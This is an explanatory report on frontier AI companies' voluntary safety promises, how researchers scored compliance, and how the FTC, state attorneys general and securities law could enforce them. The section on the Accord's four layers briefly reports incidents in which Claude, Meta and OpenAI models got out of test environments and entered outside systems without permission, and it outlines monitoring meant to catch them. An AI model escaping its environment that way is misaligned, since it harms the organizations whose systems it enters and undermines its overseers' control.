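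## What frontier AI companies have promised and how well they have kept it

No US agency can license a frontier AI model before release or recall one afterwards, so federal policy has relied heavily on developers' promises. The leading companies have made four main sets of promises: to the White House in July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, to the White House again in September 2026, and in Paris in November 2026. None of them includes a penalty for breach. The 2023 promises have the most detailed compliance record because *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored every company that signed them.

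### The 2023 White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI did not sign.

The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

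In July, these promises covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Read literally, the July wording would let a company that is always a few months behind its rivals keep releasing better models without the promises ever applying.

The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect. Biden's executive order on AI ended with the change of president, but nobody cancelled the companies' promises. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public.

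### Scoring the 16 signatories

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point if the evidence was good enough. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator.

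The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23. Apple scored lowest, with 4, though it had signed a year after the first group.

The two researchers agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments and uneven documentation. If two people using the same criteria disagree about a quarter of the time, a company accused of breaking one of these promises can usually dispute the accusation.

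The researchers gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the 53% average does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help someone steal the weights.

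Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws, on which eight companies also scored zero, because a reward is of little use if outsiders don't know about it. A company could probably also confirm that it has an insider-threat programme, as Anthropic did, without describing how the programme works.

Some of the scores are probably too high. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically received all four points for labelling such content, which raised their scores by 13 percentage points. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that undermined the same goal. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although it also encrypts messages in a way that prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children.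 Meta could reasonably answer that encryption protects privacy, which the same commitment also asked it to advance, and the commitment's wording is too broad to settle the argument.

Companies did best on promises they could keep with little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government, by signing memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models. None of the 16 earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

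The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The association has published technical reports partly to help companies comply, so membership may have raised their scores. But its members are also large developers of the kind the commitments were written for. A company that mostly builds on other people's models has few weights to protect and less to report, so Wang and colleagues recommend different commitments for different kinds of company.

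MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions on the first anniversary of the commitments, when it asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Six replied. It found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

Neither exercise could establish whether the companies behaved differently because they had signed. Developers have their own reasons to look for flaws in a model before selling it, so some of the behavior counted in the 53% would surely have happened anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report on what it changed six months after making a commitment. Their scores are now almost two years old, so they are a poor guide to how these companies behave today.

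### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies committed to developing safety frameworks, according to Transformer's *Leaked*. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing dangerous capabilities and responding to the results. This promise was better than most of those from 2023 because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

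A company also writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. Suppose a framework rules out releasing any model that could help build a biological weapon until outside experts have approved the model's safeguards. The company then trains such a model, and a rival releases a similar one. If the company changes "outside experts" to "our safety team" and releases its model with that team's approval, it has had a framework the whole time and followed the current version. Whether it has broken its promise depends on whether it promised to have a framework or to follow the one it originally published.

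There can be good reasons for a change. Early frameworks are guesses about dangers that nobody has seen, and a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing should go. But outsiders can tell an improvement from a retreat only if the company keeps the old versions available, dates each change and explains it. A waiting period before a weaker version took effect would help more, since companies will be most tempted to loosen a framework when it is about to delay a product. (Some US states now hold companies to their frameworks by law.)

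Governments could have reduced this problem by setting the thresholds themselves. In Seoul they agreed to identify the level at which a model's risk would be severe without adequate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But the draft statement for that summit, which Transformer obtained the week before, did not discuss thresholds.

### The four layers of the Accord

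The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is mostly about how a company should organize its safety work. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which describes four layers of controls and audits:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
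- **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

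The wording about hacking followed recent incidents at AI companies. Before the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from test environments onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

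In cases like these, monitoring software might detect a model connecting to a stranger's server. The checking team would look for other connections the software had missed, and the auditor would test both the software and the team's work. The board committee would hear from all of them and could insist on a fix even if it delayed a profitable release. Each layer is meant to catch failures in the one before it. Many banks and public companies have a similar arrangement.

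All four layers, however, report only to people inside the company. The signatories wrote that the arrangement would give the public confidence in the technology, but the public has no right to see any of the reports. The National Law Review also notes that the Accord does not prescribe what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee could decide that the risk is acceptable and allow the release.

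Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies have no common auditor or testing method. They can therefore also choose very different audits. One company might give an auditor three months and full access to its models, while another gives a different auditor three days and a folder of documents. Both could then announce that an independent auditor had assessed their controls.

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All six signatories are American. The Accord is written as if it applied to every company that trains or deploys frontier models, a far larger group than its signatories.

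The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might in time fill some of the gaps but carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing the companies of coordinating to "pace" AI development. When competitors agree to hold back a product, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they are acting for safety or to protect their profits.

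### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord set no dates, but members of the administration's AI task force and representatives of the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026. The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI, the company named in the Accord, though Musk runs both.

According to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have each board committee meet by then to review its company's compliance with the Accord.

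These deadlines make the Accord easier to enforce, because a company without an auditor on New Year's Day will have missed a deadline. But the auditor is due a month before the standards are, so at first it may have little to audit against. The phrase "minimum internal standards" also leaves unclear whether the six companies will share one minimum or each write its own. And a company whose board committee does not meet in January will not have broken its commitment, because it promised only to aim for a meeting that month.

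### The Super Intelligence Force and the June review

President Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

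Trump said that the group would coordinate federal policy and deal with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. His announcement did not mention any powers. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted the next day that nothing the administration had released gave the group a role in enforcing the Accord. The group took on at least part of that role in December, when it set deadlines with the signatories. In January it can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, but it still has no penalty of its own for companies that have not.

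In an interview on 12 October, reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor described a tougher approach, saying that the task force would not simply take the companies' word that the work was done. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. He cited existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as the legal basis. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman sits on the task force, can also act against false claims.

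The group is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. If that period runs from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline. The report could list which companies met the deadlines, although nobody has promised that it will.

Separately, the executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages companies to give the government access to models 30 days before public release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology. Certain operators of critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems, would get early access too. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

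This review can find dangers that a company has missed or played down, and there is a reason for secrecy, because attackers could learn what to look for from a published test of hacking ability. But the review does little to help outsiders hold a company to its commitments. A developer that gave the government 10 days instead of 30 would break no rule, and the public might never hear about it. In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to at least publish its framework for reviewing models, so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law. The administration could do this without releasing the tests.

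### The Paris Call

President Macron of France brought governments and companies together on 9 November 2026 to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing a Canadian government statement, names the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

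The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out. The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, and so did the leaders of Britain and Japan, but neither country is on the Canadian list. (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the governments that endorsed the text.)

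The developers promised more openness than they had in the Accord. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they will tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build ways to shut the models down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. If that happens, outsiders will be able to compare developers, which the European carmakers' CO2 agreement never allowed.

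Governments also promised to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to reveal that a company is ignoring its own controls. They said they would also clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The weakness is again in the follow-up. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. The signatories will only study whether to create a new mechanism for international cooperation, so the repository could remain empty for years without anyone missing a deadline.

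The table shows which of the main companies signed the two White House texts and the Paris Call, and how they scored on the 2023 commitments.

| Company | White House 2023 | Score at end of 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | 83% | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | 80% | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | 77% | Signed | No |
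| Microsoft | Signed | 73% | No | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | 67% | No | No |
| Meta | Signed | 67% | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Signed | 50% | Signed | No |
| Cohere | Signed | 43% | No | Signed |
| Apple | Signed | 13% | No | No |
| xAI | No | – | Signed | No |
| Mistral AI | No | – | No | Signed |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three, and they have the two highest scores. This may mean that companies that take such promises seriously are more willing to make them, or just that both are used to publishing safety documents. Four of the six companies in the Accord have not made the Paris promise to publish test results, so the public still depends on what those four choose to release.

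### Which broken promises would anyone notice?

The promises differ a great deal in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them:

| Promise | What would break it | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Report a model's limitations (2023) | Releasing a covered model without such a report | Yes, by looking for the report |
| Protect model weights (2023) | No clear threshold | Rarely, unless someone steals them or an employee speaks up |
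| Have a safety framework (Seoul) | Not having one | Yes, but not whether the company follows it |
| Hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 (Accord) | Having no auditor on that date | Only if the company or the auditor confirms it |
| Have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (Accord) | Not trying to | No |
| Publish test results that are not sensitive (Paris Call) | Holding such results back | Partly, since someone has to decide what is sensitive |

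The promises that outsiders can check most easily are mostly to produce a document or appoint somebody. It is much harder for them to tell whether a model is safe to release or whether its weights are secure. A company could therefore keep every promise that outsiders can check and still be careless about safety or security.

None of the four texts names anyone to decide whether a company has broken a promise. Academics judged compliance with the 2023 commitments on their own initiative, using only what the companies had published. California could suspend Cruise's permits when it found that the company had misrepresented safety information, but no comparable authority was required to act on a score of 13%.

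Relying on companies to report their own failures can also discourage disclosure. The public knows about the Claude incidents because Anthropic disclosed them. If customers and politicians punish only the companies that disclose, the others will learn to say less. Requiring companies to report serious incidents reduces this problem, as it did for driverless car crashes, because a careful company no longer looks worse for being honest.

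### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Self-policing has better arguments behind it than that slogan suggests.

Developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and they can change a test within days of discovering a new danger. Wang and colleagues, who are hardly soft on the companies, accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, concentrate on something other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one set of practices in countries with different laws. Clayton has compared the task to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve developed risk models jointly with the firms they oversaw. (Those regulators could also punish a bank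 that ignored the result.)

A voluntary accord can also start sooner than a law. The signatories are supposed to have auditors about three months after signing, while carmakers get at least five years to comply with the federal standard on automatic braking. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a starting point for standards across the industry. Kupor adds that slowing American developers would not stop the country's adversaries from advancing, though this is an argument against delay rather than checking.

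Critics reply that promises without regulators have already failed. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, does not object to the content of the Paris Call, but he told Global News that without people to follow up, "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." He overstates the case, since all 20 carmakers kept their pledge on automatic braking. But the carmakers had a percentage to reach, and NHTSA and the insurers' institute published every company's results each year. The AI companies have given the public no comparable targets or results.

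A developer can stay flexible without being secretive. Even if it replaced its whole method every month, it could still publish who tested each model, how much access the tester had, and whether it released the model against the tester's advice.

The threat of legislation behind the Accord is also unclear. The Accord ends by saying that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the measures into law, yet Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a company facing so weak a threat will promise little. The pressure from the states and Congress is stronger. Several states have passed laws on AI safety, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same measures as the Accord, including independent evaluation. If it passes, a company that has already hired a good auditor will have less to change, so the signatories have a reason to take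 their December deadlines seriously even if the White House never acts against a company that misses one.

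## Treating a broken safety promise as deception

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also have broken the law if the promise misled its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Section 5 doesn't require companies to make promises, but it covers any they make to consumers, including a promise to follow a voluntary code.

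*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a legal analysis dated four days after the first White House AI commitments, argued that the FTC could enforce them on this basis. The argument runs as follows:

1. A public promise about safety is a representation to consumers.
2. The representation misleads them if the company does not keep the promise.
3. The promise matters to consumers when they choose or use the product.
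4. The FTC can therefore act against a company that breaks it.

### The legal test

In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) said it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It must also be "material", meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC's examples of deception include failing to perform promised services. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. It does not have to show that anyone believed the claim, and its test does not include the company's motives.

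The 2023 analysis applied this test to the first seven companies. Their senior officials had publicly affirmed eight principles at the White House, and at least some of the companies had repeated them on their own websites. According to the analysis, words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies "wiggle room", but some commitments were specific enough to enforce immediately, such as testing models for a list of risks and publicly reporting what the models can and cannot do. Reporting capabilities was also the one promise that all 16 eventual signatories kept, at least in part, so the FTC had the least need to enforce a commitment that was clearly within its power.

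### The precedent in privacy law

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises like these before. European law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, but American companies could receive it under two successive programmes, Safe Harbor from 2000 and Privacy Shield from 2016. A company joined by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it followed a set of privacy principles. (This was a voluntary declaration, unlike the self-certification that US law requires of carmakers.)

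Joining Privacy Shield was voluntary, but according to Morgan Lewis (2017), a company that joined had to accept the authority of the FTC or the Department of Transportation. The Commerce Department kept the list of members, and the FTC took action against companies that broke their commitments.

Most of the early cases were simple disputes over whether a company belonged to the privacy program it claimed to belong to. *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* reports 36 settlements since 2009 over claims to belong to Safe Harbor, and only three over breaches of its privacy principles. Hunton's *Four Companies Settle FTC Allegations Related to Privacy Shield Misrepresentations* reports 21 Privacy Shield cases by December 2019. The FTC (2023) told the European Commission that many companies in these cases had certified once, failed to renew each year, and kept claiming to be members.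 Others had never finished certifying.

The FTC could prove such cases by comparing a company's website with a list. It could about as easily catch an Accord signatory that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be more like the three harder cases.

The FTC later brought more cases about what companies did with people's data. The case numbers below come from the FTC's *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement*.

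| Company | Case | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo Health, a fertility-tracking app | Docket No. C-4747 | It gave users' health information to analytics firms after promising to keep it private | Notify users and tell the firms to destroy the data |
| CafePress, an online shop | File No. 192 3209 | It failed to secure customers' data and covered up a major breach | Strengthen its logins, encrypt Social Security numbers, and have a third party assess its security |
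| Twitter | No. 3:22-cv-03070, Northern District of California | It used data collected for account security to sell targeted advertising, violating an earlier order | Pay $150 million and offer secure logins that need no phone number |

Orders like these usually also require a company to keep records showing its compliance and to give a copy of the order to the employees responsible. The CafePress order is especially relevant to AI because the company had to give the FTC a copy of the outside assessment that could be made public. The Accord's signatories have also promised outside assessments, but only their own boards are sure to see the results unless an FTC order makes them public.

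Leaving Privacy Shield did not always release a company from its promise. In December 2019 the FTC required two former members to keep protecting the data they had collected as members, or to return or delete it. The FTC continued to enforce companies' promises under Privacy Shield after the EU's highest court struck down the programme's legal basis in July 2020.

This precedent has limits. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have rarely had to decide how far the theory goes. Unlike the Accord, Privacy Shield also required members to renew their certification every year and let European authorities refer suspected breaches to the FTC.

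### Did the companies promise their customers anything?

A signatory of the Accord could argue that it made a political pledge to the president, not a claim about a product. That argument is harder to make because the text, as reproduced by The Western Journal, calls on companies to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Trump wrote afterwards that the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), though this is his description, not theirs.

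Statements by company leaders are better evidence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta posted that the commitments should give people "more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended. His post looks much more like a message to customers, and the FTC can act on promises made in blog posts and public forums as well as in advertisements.

It may be harder to show that the promise mattered to customers. The victims of the hacking that preceded the Accord were not necessarily customers, and someone choosing a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care how well its developer contains an unreleased model.

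Business customers probably care more. A bank that lets an AI agent work inside its computer systems will want to know whether the agent might access systems that belong to someone else. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group, so it could build its case around business customers.

### Are "robust controls" too vague to be false?

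The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", exaggerated sales talk that ordinary customers do not take seriously. It also tends to leave honest opinions alone if consumers understand them as opinions. This could help the Accord's signatories, who wrote about what they "believe" each company "should" do. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called those words unfalsifiable.

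The puffery and opinion defences both have limits. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. The FTC can also act on an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, or that people reasonably take as a statement of fact. A customer who reads that six companies "are committed to" outside audits will probably assume that the companies are arranging them.

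If a company had no controls, calling them "robust" would be false under any definition. A company with weak controls is a harder case, and probably a more common one. The FTC would need experts to explain what robust controls look like, and the company would hire experts who disagreed. The signatories have promised minimum standards by 31 January 2027. These could help the FTC, because a company could hardly call its controls robust if they fell below a standard it had helped write.

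### Did the company mean to keep its word?

A company can break a promise without having lied. Suppose it signs the Accord intending to hire an auditor by 31 December, and the auditor pulls out on the 30th. In an ordinary fraud case, a plaintiff would generally have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise. The FTC's test doesn't require this, but the company could still argue that reasonable people understand a promise as a statement of present plans, and that it did plan to hire an auditor when it signed.

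This defence gets weaker with time. If the company still has no auditor in March but its website still advertises its commitment to outside audits, the website is now misleading, whatever the company intended in September. The FTC used the same reasoning against businesses that kept claiming to be members of a privacy programme after their certification had lapsed.

The FTC could enforce safety pledges much more easily if each signatory had to confirm its compliance publicly once a year, because a statement such as "an independent auditor tested our controls this year" is either true or false. Volkswagen's "clean diesel" advertising was easier to challenge than a safety pledge because it made claims about cars already on sale, whose emissions engineers could measure.

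### Weak remedies for a first violation

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can obtain an order, usually by agreement, that requires the company to stop and sets conditions for the future. A final order "carries the force of law", according to Morgan Lewis, and a company that violates it can face civil penalties. Twitter paid $150 million for violating an existing order.

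In 2023 the maximum penalty was $50,120 per violation, or per day of a continuing violation. If a court treated a year-long breach as one continuing violation, the maximum would be about $18.3 million (365 × $50,120). A company that saved $50 million a year by skipping a safety measure would still save more than it paid. But if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum for 1,000 customers would be about $50 million, and a popular AI product has far more than 1,000 customers.

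The FTC used to have a quicker way to recover money for consumers. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a court for an injunction, and for years courts agreed that they could order other remedies in the same case, including repayment. That agreement ended in 2019, when one appeals court reversed its earlier position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

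A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). On 22 April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not authorize such payments. The FTC can still seek them under another part of the act, but it must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

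Refunds would be an awkward remedy for a broken safety promise. If a customer paid $20 a month for a chatbot that worked well, it is hard to say how much less it was worth because the developer never had the audit it promised. The owner of a website that the developer's model hacked may have lost much more, but never bought the product and so has no payment to be refunded.

An order that changes what the company does would be more useful. It could make a developer hire the auditor it had promised, or publish the results. Such an order would sit at a middle level of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, between persuasion and heavy penalties, although the FTC has to find and prove a breach before it can reach that level.

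### Tesla and the name "Autopilot"

A state agency that issues licences can put more pressure on a company than the FTC can in a first case. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its licensing power against Tesla's marketing of driver-assistance features, in cases 21-02188 and 21-02189. According to the department's statement, reproduced in SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* (2026), Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since May 2021. The site also described a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars could not drive themselves.

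The department filed its accusations in November 2023. Tesla then changed one name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that "Autopilot" was misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars.

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, putting the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and giving Tesla 60 days to stop misusing the name "Autopilot". Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in California, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend its sales, as the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reports.

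The threat to Tesla's sales evidently worked, since within about two months the company gave up a name it had defended for years. But that was nearly five years after the advertising began, whereas California had suspended the driverless-taxi company Cruise 22 days after a crash. And because the case was about Tesla's words, the company could comply by changing its marketing, without changing how its cars drove.

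Tesla's customers have had less success so far. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group over Tesla's claims about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same allegedly false statement on Tesla's website.

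The same problem would probably be worse for customers suing over the Accord, because few of them are likely to have read it. The FTC does not have to show who saw a claim, which is a good reason to leave such cases to a public agency.

### How the FTC treats AI companies now

The FTC has become more lenient about what AI products can do but is still pursuing companies that lie about them. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this a "dual approach". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review past cases and avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It decided that a tool is not illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud.

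False claims about AI can still be expensive. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about what they would earn with its products. Workado, which allegedly overstated the accuracy of its AI-text detector, was ordered to stop making unsupported claims but, according to Skadden, paid nothing. A frontier developer that exaggerated its safety controls would be more like Workado, because its customers would have trouble showing that they had lost money.

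The FTC may be willing to interpret deception broadly. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI systems that steer their answers towards undisclosed goals. The FTC thinks consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, partly because of how companies market them (Inside Privacy, 2026). A company that secretly designs its system for another purpose may therefore be deceiving them. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, calls this a "fairly aggressive theory". If the FTC can find an implied promise of accuracy in the general marketing of chatbots, it should have less trouble treating a broken express promise of outside audits as deceptive.

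The FTC's investigation of frontier developers could test this. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, without announcing any violation. The inquiry had already been under way for months, according to Keith (2026) in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks after confirming the inquiry, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI compulsory demands for information, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands reportedly cover security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). With those documents, the FTC could compare what the companies said about safety with what they did. Compulsory demands also let it obtain information the companies keep secret, which was unavailable to the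 researchers who scored the 2023 commitments from public evidence alone.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One of the group's tasks is to consider how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. Ferguson has said that the FTC will enforce existing law strictly. He has also questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

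Ferguson's two jobs could make the Accord easier to enforce. He sits on the task force that set the December deadlines, and he heads the FTC, which can investigate a company for falsely claiming to have met them. But the task force reports to Trump, who arranged the Accord, has praised the companies' "self-policing" and wants them to stay ahead of China. A finding that one of them had deceived the public would embarrass him. If the FTC dropped a case, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the evidence was weak or the case was inconvenient.

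### State attorneys general

Enforcement by state attorneys general partly addresses that worry, because they do not report to the president. They enforce consumer protection laws that are "virtually identical" to the FTC's, according to the 2023 analysis.

On 14 October 2026, the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate cases. They accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, and allege that it misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

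These are still allegations, and OpenAI may have addressed some of the problems when it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. "Adequate" testing is nearly as vague as "robust" controls. If one of these cases reaches judgment, the court may have to decide how much testing a customer could reasonably expect, and other courts could use its answer when they consider the Accord.

The states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's safety practices. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas is also asking for limits on advanced AI testing and on the development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place. Those limits go far beyond correcting a misleading statement, and a judge may well think a consumer protection case is the wrong place to decide on them.

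State cases can involve far larger sums than the FTC usually obtains from AI companies. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and promised stronger child-safety measures. But that litigation was about harm to children, and a state that could show only that a company lacked an auditor it had promised should expect much less.

The FTC's July proposal suggests that federal law may override state AI laws that force companies to deceive consumers. The eight lawsuits should be fairly safe from this argument because they rely on general consumer protection law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours lighter regulation, noted in its comments to the FTC that courts have not read the federal act as barring all state law on deceptive marketing. It also doubted that judges would give the proposal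 much weight.

### Promises that investors rely on

Securities law separately protects investors who are misled by a safety promise. A company may not make false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy or sell its shares. An investor's claim therefore doesn't depend on whether the Accord was addressed to chatbot users. If an AI company's leader says publicly that its models are under control, shareholders are part of the audience, and a serious incident could cost them a lot of money.

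The sums can be large because they depend on the share price. If a company is worth $1 trillion and its shares fall by 2% when the truth comes out, investors lose $20 billion. They could recover only part of this, because only those who bought shares at the inflated price would have a claim, and they would have to show that the false statement caused their loss. But even 0.1% of the total, or $20 million, would be more than the $18.3 million that a year's violation of an FTC order might cost.

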